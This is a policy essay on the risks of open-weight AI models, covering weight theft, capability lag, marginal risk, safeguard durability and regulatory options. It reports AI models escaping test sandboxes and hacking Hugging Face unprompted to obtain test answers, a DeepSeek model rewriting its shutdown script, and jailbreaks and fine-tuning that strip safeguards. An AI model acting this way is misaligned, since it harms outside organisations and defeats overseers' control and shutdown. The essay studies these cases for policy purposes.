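A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model. The law is much clearer on this kind of theft than on distillation. Breaking into a developer's computers is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and an employee who secretly takes the weights can be guilty of trade secret theft. The maximum prison sentence for an individual who steals trade secrets is ten years, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government.

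These penalties cannot recover the file, so security before the theft matters more. Both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 address it. One measure is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that copying a file of more than a terabyte takes long enough that somebody may notice.

Reporting duties are less consistent. The EU's voluntary code asks for an initial report within five days when a serious breach involves stolen weights. Under California's SB 53, developers must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Two federal proposals would require developers to disclose unauthorised access to weights. One would also create an oversight centre in the Commerce Department, and the other, from Senator Jerry Moran, would require the department to tell Congress about the gravest threats within 48 hours (PYMNTS).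 With prompt reports, defenders would at least know that criminals or spies might have a stolen model.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Customer checks do not protect against failures in a developer's own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. It had reduced their refusals and turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous replies. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages and used it to get out.

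The models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its production database. Nobody had told them to attack the company. A Hugging Face analysis cited by the Daily Signal counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

OpenAI had not published the weights of these models, and no outside customer was involved. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the break-in, but it helped afterwards because OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the prototype.

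The voluntary framework might not have prevented it either, because the government's 30 days come shortly before release and OpenAI said it never intended to release the prototype. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The accord's promise to control models during training comes closer to this, but it is voluntary. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models reached other organisations' systems.

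A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer-misuse law. Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue the models' autonomy is no defence. The statute punishes people who *knowingly* access a computer without permission, so the court may have to decide whether a company can do so through a model it did not tell to attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's defenders first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when it would usually have taken days, and running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

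Mishcon de Reya concludes that restricting defenders' tools achieves almost nothing if the threat includes a laboratory that has switched off its own safeguards, as was the case with this attacker. The same restrictions may still hinder criminals who depend on a hosted model, and Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures.

Verified access would have helped Hugging Face if the company had had it before the attack, which spread through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI admitted the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme only afterwards. Providers could approve hospitals, banks and major software platforms in advance, since an organisation under attack cannot wait for an identity check. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines.

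## Evidence on how much open release adds to risk

Hugging Face's defenders could run GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published its weights, but criminals could download them too. Whether such a release makes people less safe depends on its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what attackers could already do.

### Counting only the added harm

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups try to break into hospitals every year, and 50 succeed using search engines, older models and whatever hosted services they can get. A company then publishes a better model, and 65 succeed the next year. The marginal harm is 15 break-ins, even if all 65 groups used the new model, because 50 would have succeeded without it.

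If a rival would have published an equally good model four months later, the release only made the harm start sooner, and the company is responsible for about five extra break-ins. Hospitals can also use the model to fix flaws in their own systems. If those fixes stop eight of the 65 break-ins, the net increase over a full year is seven.

Looking only at the marginal risk of each release can hide the total risk when companies publish models one after another. Suppose five companies each publish a slightly better model than the last, and each release adds three break-ins. Every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, although together they have added 15. A government judging a single release should compare it with the models already public. If it is choosing a policy for all releases, it should compare a world with all five models to a world with none of them.

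The US government's main review of open weights, in 2024, relied on this idea. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter called the marginal risk for hacking unclear, since attackers could already find free tools online. It suggested that the largest near-term increase might be in phishing, or deceptive messages. NTIA advised against restricting weights "at this time". It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access to models.

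The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now does much of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, though not solely because of NTIA, since the government had announced CAISI's predecessor in 2023. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) 22 days after the model's release. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot posted the weights. The monitoring has not led to limits on publication, and as of December 2026 the US government has not stopped any developer from publishing weights.

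### How far open models trail closed ones

The time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open one gives defenders a chance to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had previously measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

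In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported the research group Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, performed at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The delay is shorter on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Earlier estimates were a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months in May, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

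| What the test measured | Date | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Index of hacking ability | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Index of general ability | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The figures differ partly because they cover different models and abilities. Epoch AI published its estimate for hacking before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. Open models are not always furthest behind in hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

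The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. AISI compared release dates, so its figure for GLM-5.2 is fixed. Raschka counts up to the present day. By that count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed.

Public tests can overstate the abilities of open models because developers may have trained on the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

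An open model released only a short time after a closed one can also be much less capable. CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and scored how far they got towards a full exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, while Mythos Preview, announced only ten weeks earlier, scored 57 per cent. AISI warns that its four-month figure, which compares GLM-5.2 with a model from February, does not predict how soon open models will match the jump that closed models made in April.

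### What defenders can do with the delay

Google's Project Zero allows a total of about four months to write and install a patch. If open models are four months behind closed ones, defenders have time to fix only the flaws they find almost as soon as the closed model appears. With a seven-month delay, they can search for about three months and still fix what they find before open models catch up.

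This assumes that defenders have the closed model and that someone writes the patches. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) credits Project Glasswing's partners with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. But maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by November, so defenders left much of their head start unused.

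The delay ends when the first developer publishes. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, had already been available for almost a month. Blocking Ergo would have gained defenders little or no time, unless Ergo is unusually good at some dangerous task that the general index does not measure.

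Price also affects marginal risk, because an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's researchers, imitating a low-skilled hacker, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox during the patch gap, when a fix is public but has not yet reached users. The model could use only information that was public when each version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers told it to look for such fixes and then left it to work alone. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise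 which changes repaired security flaws.

The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding setup costs. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including a realistic test environment and trial runs.

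The test mainly measured how well GLM-5.3 could turn other people's fixes into attacks, which is easier than finding unknown flaws. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed one flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release. They spent about another $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome without success, though they think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

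A closed model could already do this kind of work. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. But Anthropic gave that model only to chosen organisations, and without it most attackers would have needed considerable skill and time before GLM-5.3 was released. The release therefore probably added a lot to the capabilities of unskilled attackers but little to those of major intelligence agencies.

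An exploit is also only one part of an attack. A criminal would have to get people to visit the page, take a file worth having, and use any stolen passwords before their owners noticed. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so an exploit that takes two days to build may work for only about five more days. But criminals have long experience of luring people to web pages, and one employee's stolen login can be enough to enter a company's network.

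GLM-5.3 is much less reliable at complete attacks. It finished three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In AISI's tests, the older GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of a 32-step attack on a simulated network with no defenders.

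### Whether safeguards last

None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the Epoch AI researchers, including Z.ai, refused their requests. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions that CAISI asked, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI saw no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks.

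Better refusals would reduce misuse by people who use hosted copies and lack the skill to change a model. They would not stop a capable attacker, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights. Earlier safeguards had failed after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their other abilities did not get worse.

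This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of weights, but it has limits. The longest attack tested used about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the usual estimate of training compute. One H100 chip can do that in less than a day, and a well-funded group could train for much longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool, so filtering does less to stop a person who already has the right documents.

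New training data can restore what a developer left out. NTIA quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

In modular training, a newer approach, text on a dangerous subject can change only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes before release. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after an older removal method. However, their model had only 254 million weights. Kimi K3 has about 11,000 times as many, and the result may not hold at that size.

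Neither method works well against hacking. A developer can remove much of the specialised text about dangerous biological viruses and still have a useful general model. But the knowledge needed to attack a program is largely the same as the knowledge needed to write and repair one, so removing it would make the model much less useful to programmers.

### The warnings of April and the record since

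When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread and that the results "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, because the model would let attackers find unknown flaws in nearly all software.

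Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, disagreed in the early autumn. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that little had changed more than a month after its release. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

After the severe software flaws of Black October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept to his view but admitted to being nervous about it and noted that he is not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for a costly, forced change in how companies handle software. He still distinguished technology companies working harder to protect their customers from public infrastructure breaking down. He thought the chaos had so far affected mainly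 those who run large digital products.

Anthropic was right that the ability would spread quickly, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after the warning. The predictions of disaster have not come true. There have been serious break-ins, such as those at South Korean banks, and a great deal of emergency patching, but no general collapse of public services. Lambert's forecast that attacks would grow faster fits these events best.

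His claim about April is much harder to support. By August, large companies had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. They would not have had that head start if the model had leaked the day it was announced. The delay may therefore be why the release of GLM-5.3 was followed by calm.

The record is also short and incomplete. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. Defenders benefit from open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did in July, and nobody has measured which side gains more. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance.

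### Biology needs separate evidence

AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. This warning matters most for biological weapons, where the possible harm is greater and the evidence is weaker.

Many biology tests consist only of questions for a model to answer. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gives useless instructions would do badly on this test of safeguards without adding much to the risk.

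Comparing people who have a model with people who do not is a more direct way to measure marginal risk. In a RAND study from January 2024, teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Access to a model made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. NTIA cited the study and concluded that no model of the time offered more help than the internet.

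*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a later trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

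This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but is weak evidence about those of late 2026, which are far more capable. Even in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to some of their closed models because they could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons.

OpenAI also ran a rare test of marginal risk on an open-weight model, gpt-oss. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it was at most slightly better than the open-weight models already available. Other developers could run the same test before each release, although the result depends on how hard they try to make the model dangerous and on which models are public at the time.

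NTIA points out that information may not be the greatest obstacle to making a biological weapon, because production also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. A model attacking software can retry a failed exploit within minutes, as GLM-5.3 did for hours with Firefox. A laboratory experiment may take days, and a beginner may not understand why it failed.

If an attack succeeds, however, the damage is much harder to repair. Mozilla can send a corrected Firefox to its users over the internet within days. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but even with exceptional speed and funding, the first large vaccination campaigns in Britain and the United States began only in December. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to give them one at a time. A delay of four to seven months before an open model arrives would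 therefore be too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, but governments could use it for faster measures, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and customers.

The absence of attacks is also weaker evidence about risk in biology than in cybersecurity. Criminals attack computers every day, so a more capable open-weight model could produce a visible rise in attacks within months. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be likely even if the annual risk had doubled.

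## Whether one category of open-model risk is workable

Evidence about hacking risks is little help in judging biological ones, so a single rule for all open-weight models would have to rest on what they share regardless of what they can do, which is that anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. That could support a simple rule, such as requiring a licence for every release, but it would treat a student's chatbot the same as a model that can break into computers.

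### The case for one category

No developer, whether Meta, Moonshot or a hobbyist, can recall published weights, see who uses them or keep the safeguards in place. Publication is also easy to verify. An official can check in a minute whether the public can download a model's weights, while measuring how much the model would help an attacker takes weeks, and experts may disagree about the result.

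Testing mistakes also matter more for published weights. Suppose testers miss a dangerous ability and somebody discovers it a month after release. The host of a closed model can then fix or withdraw it, so the public is exposed for about a month. If the weights are public, the exposure lasts until better defences make the ability harmless. If that takes two years, the same mistake exposes people for 24 times as long.

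This has already happened with image models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that people discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could generate child sexual abuse material. Its distributor eventually withdrew the file, but copies kept circulating.

A downloaded model can also behave worse than the hosted version of the same model. In late November the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) puts the rate of this behaviour at 12 per cent with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent without them. Someone who tests only the hosted service would therefore underestimate the risk of the downloaded model.

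These are good reasons to take more care before an open release than before a hosted one, but they do not show that most open releases are dangerous. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others. An agency that had to license them all would spend nearly all its time on models that nobody is worried about.

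### Five worries under one label

People who warn about open models may worry about misuse, Chinese influence, dependence on a supplier, copied technology or flaws in open-source software. One way to separate these worries is to ask what would change if the developer had kept the weights private.

If developers hosted their models instead of releasing the weights, misuse would be easier to control, because a host can monitor requests and close accounts. Any hidden behaviour that a Chinese developer had trained into a model would remain, and customers would also have to send their data to the developer's servers. Customers would depend more on the supplier, since a company like Airbnb could no longer keep running its own copy if the supplier cut it off. A laboratory that had distilled an American model would keep the abilities it had copied. Hosting would not affect a flaw in an image library,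 because the library has no weights.

Only misuse, then, depends mainly on whether the weights are public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues in a post on the company's website that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

A category limited to open models would also leave out closed models with the same abilities. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before anyone outside the company could use them. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a hacking test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and then altered another company's internal systems. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes this incident and adds that the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, though it did not enter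 anyone else's systems. A rule that applied only at publication would have prevented none of these failures.

### Five ways to draw the line

A law could define the category by a model's licence, which a lawyer can check in an hour. The EU relies on licences for its open-source exemption, which gives developers a reason to choose an open licence. A law that put extra duties on open licences would give them a reason to avoid one. A developer could forbid some commercial use, so that the model fell outside the legal definition of open source, and still let anyone download it. The law would also apply to thousands of harmless translation models with permissive licences. Criminals ignore licence terms, so the terms are almost no guide to how dangerous a model is.

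Training compute is the only measure of a model that developers know roughly before training starts. But a laboratory can stay below a compute threshold by distilling someone else's model, which can produce a similar model with much less computing. Specialised models can also be worrying at a smaller scale. Evo 2, an open model of DNA sequences, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual estimate, its training took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

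A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Ben Brooks, former head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, calls the result a "regulatory cliff" in AI Frontiers. An open developer that crosses the threshold may suddenly face uncertain liability for what strangers do with its model.

A model's **measured capability** is the criterion most closely tied to harm, but also the one developers can most easily manipulate. They can test half-heartedly or train the model to fail the questions they expect. Users may later make the model more capable with fine-tuning or better tools. A test of hacking ability would also cover the models that defenders use. A high score is therefore a reason for extra precautions, but not enough to justify a ban.

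**Country of origin.** A model's origin can be unclear, because an American company can fine-tune a Chinese model and rename it, or a Chinese laboratory can publish through a foreign subsidiary. A rule based on origin would cover a small Qwen model that summarises emails on a laptop, but not a careless developer in another country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Origin still matters in critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

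*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the August framework exempts open-weight models from American companies. A company can therefore avoid review by publishing a model's weights, an irreversible step. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing Muse Spark 1.1 but not version 1.2 merely because Meta made a business decision to publish the newer model's weights. Depending on how officials interpret "state-of-the-art", the framework could also delay a closed model that is no better at hacking than an open-weight model anyone can already download.

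Measured capability is the best of the five criteria for deciding how much care a release needs, although the measurements could be manipulated. The other four depend more on a developer's paperwork, budget, location or business model than on what an attacker could do with the model.

### Seven cases

The table applies the tools from earlier sections to seven cases that people might discuss as open-model risk.

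| Case | Main harm | Act to regulate | Tool that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open chatbot | Bad advice or scam messages, which many other tools can also produce | Harmful use, or selling a faulty service built on it | Ordinary consumer and criminal law, with no special duty on release |
| A strong Chinese open-weight model | Hacking by criminals; hidden behaviour in important systems | Use in government and critical infrastructure, since US law can hardly reach the publication | Procurement rules, limits in critical infrastructure, faster patching, and talks with China |
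| An open biology model | Help with making a dangerous virus | Publishing the weights; selling synthetic DNA | Tests before release, filtered training data, and checks on DNA orders |
| A nudification model | Sexual images of people who did not consent | Making, supplying or offering the model | A ban based on purpose, and removal by hosting sites |
| A closed model with advanced hacking ability | Attacks by customers, or by the model during tests | Internal testing and serving customers | Secure test environments, staged access, customer checks and monitoring |
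| An open model distilled from a closed one | Loss to the original developer; abilities released without its safeguards | Collecting replies through false accounts; then publishing the weights | Account detection, contract claims or the Entity List; then the same tests as for any other open model |
| A flaw in an open-source library | Break-ins on every device that contains it | Disclosing and repairing the flaw | Coordinated disclosure, duties on manufacturers, and money for maintainers |

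The biology case covers two types of model. A chatbot can explain laboratory work to a beginner, while a biological design tool such as Evo 2 works with genetic sequences and mainly helps people who already have scientific training. Özcan and colleagues compared two 2025 reports, one on each type. The US National Academies found that design tools could not yet produce a pandemic virus on their own. RAND warned that chatbots were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology.

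Closed chatbots belong in the same assessment. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. The paper also warns that export rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be increasing the danger. A new law on biology models would need clear exceptions for people who test safeguards, or it could make the mistake that the Commerce Department almost made with software flaws in 2015.

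A ban on nudification models is simple to apply only when the developer built the model for that purpose. It would not have covered the original release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was a general image model. A duty to test before release would work better here, because the publisher could have tested what the model would draw and removed abusive images from the training data.

Whether distillation involved unlawful copying should be decided separately from whether the resulting model may be released. The industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, describes distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and asks for targeted legal remedies against unlawful copying. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports a related fear, that treating distillation as theft would in practice restrict open models whose developers had copied nothing.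 The fear is reasonable, because a developer cannot easily prove where all its training data came from. A court should ask for evidence of false accounts or broken contracts, and testers should measure what the model can do regardless of whether it was distilled.

### What each side wants and sells

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

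Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted the industry letter on 24 July, when it had 25 signatories, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The signatories argue that open weights let a small business build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. They also argue that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They want public investment in computing power and shared training data, and safety rules tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

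Many of them would profit from this policy. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to people who run open models, CoreWeave rents out such chips, and DoorDash uses Chinese models to save money. Their arguments about cost and control are still sound, but the standard of demonstrated harm is harder to accept. It can work for hacking, because defenders can learn from an attack what to repair, but in biology the first demonstrated harm might be an epidemic.

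Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputed the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He thought tests should settle these questions for each model.

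Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if the tests kept strong free competitors off the market, though Amodei's proposal also applies to Anthropic's own models. PPC Land repeats an unnamed source's claim that leading laboratories or their allies had proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months. The source did not name the laboratories, so the claim does not contradict Amodei's denial.

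OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and publishes open ones. It signed the letter late. In a policy statement, it said that safety duties should fall on a few well-resourced laboratories and should not "become open-weights policy by another name". But it has also warned officials about distillation. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics disputes this and wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

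### Whether tests favour large companies

David Sacks, now an outside adviser to the White House, thinks Amodei's approach amounts to regulatory capture, in which a company persuades the government to write rules that only that company can easily follow. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks expects models to wait in long queues for approval, like drivers at an American licensing office, while China adopts no such rules.

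Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to support rules that exempt smaller companies and less capable models. Kahn adds that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although he accepts that large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors visit restaurants that are already open. While a laboratory waits for permission to publish a model, the model loses value every week, and rivals may be ahead in the queue.

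Tests can be expensive, as Epoch AI's Firefox project showed. A company that trains the most advanced models can easily afford them, but a university department may not be able to. Exempting small and weak models largely addresses the concern that universities and start-ups can't afford the tests.

It does not answer Brooks, who is also concerned with large open developers. He argues that companies with closed models can comply more easily with licensing, export and liability rules because they keep control of the product. He is right, but much of the disadvantage for open developers comes from the release itself. A test that ignored the missing filters would equalize the burdens on open and closed developers by overlooking the difference that matters to the public. Brooks accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release and a written explanation of the decision to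 publish, so he and Amodei nearly agree on that narrow point.

The choice of examiner also matters. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a standards body modelled on the one that American stockbrokers fund to supervise themselves. Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Google sells closed models, and a body that depended on such companies for its budget would strengthen Sacks's complaint. Public funding, published criteria and a fixed deadline for each decision would reduce that problem.

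### Reviewing open models and releasing them in tiers

MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models as a group would be "a terrible idea". He wants the government to review them under the same programme as closed models and to prohibit those that fail. He answers the objection that people would download a prohibited model anyway by arguing that most would need a site like Hugging Face or a large cloud company, and that American law can reach both. He compares this with gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

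He is right about ordinary users and careless criminals, because a government that takes down a dangerous model makes it harder to find and run. But one surviving copy of a model can supply everybody, whereas guns have to be made and smuggled one at a time. Banning a model after its release might therefore stop most users but not the few who would do the most damage.

MacCarthy also argues that people can remove the safeguards from closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them. This argument is weaker because a host can refuse harmful training examples and close the user's account. His example of the two Muse Spark versions is a better argument for common tests.

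Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank that does not sell models, propose matching openness to the evidence of safety. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model is above a safety threshold but still valuable to science, its developer would let only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank limits access to its medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights.

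The proposal responds to an inconsistency between companies. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its closed Opus 4 model in case it could help people make weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 model with few restrictions, and that model did better on general benchmarks. The benchmarks did not measure the same risks, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous, but each company decided alone what the public should be exposed to.

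The tier for verified researchers is the weak part of the proposal because the weights could leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA release did within a week. Medical databases also have rules and contracts, but a leak of medical records mainly harms the people in them, while a leaked model could help attackers anywhere. A sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models, but it is a type of hosted access. The proposal therefore implies that some models may be too capable for any open release, a possibility that Özcan and colleagues raise themselves.

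### One threshold with different duties

A compromise would combine these proposals by applying the same capability threshold to developers of open and closed models, with no special duties below it. Above it, both would have to test their models before release. A closed developer could rely on filters, customer checks and its power to withdraw the model, but an open developer would have to show that its model was acceptable without any of these safeguards and after a determined effort to remove its refusals.

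DeepSeek published a policy much like this on 3 December. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy requires separate approvals for hosted service and for open weights. DeepSeek would remove its own filters and then rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

- **L1** models are weaker than the best existing open model in that area, and DeepSeek can publish them under its standard procedure.
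- **L2** models match or exceed the best open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to unacceptable dangers, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get its ethics committee's approval.
- **L3** models match or exceed the leading closed ones. DeepSeek can publish their weights only if the analysis shows a documented safety margin, and the committee must approve.

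Rating each area separately is a strength, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be the best at one dangerous task. But L1 and L2 depend on how a model compares with other models. If a careless rival publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming safer. Progress in closed models could also move an L3 model to L2. The analysis of unacceptable dangers partly corrects for this, but it is not required for L1 models.

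DeepSeek would also be judging itself. The committee consists of the company's managers and staff, who can invite outside experts, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish the full analysis for DeepSeek's strongest models. Guancha noticed on 4 December that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so it is unclear whether it still applies.

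### Testing before publication

A capability test has to take place after a model exists but before it is published, while its release can still be prevented. Training compute is a poor measure of danger, but a government could use it to identify which models to test. It could require any developer planning a large training run to give notice and reserve time for tests, then base the developer's duties on the results. Crossing the compute threshold would lead only to a test, so a harmless model would be delayed but would not face permanent restrictions.

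Specialised biology models would need a lower compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 22.

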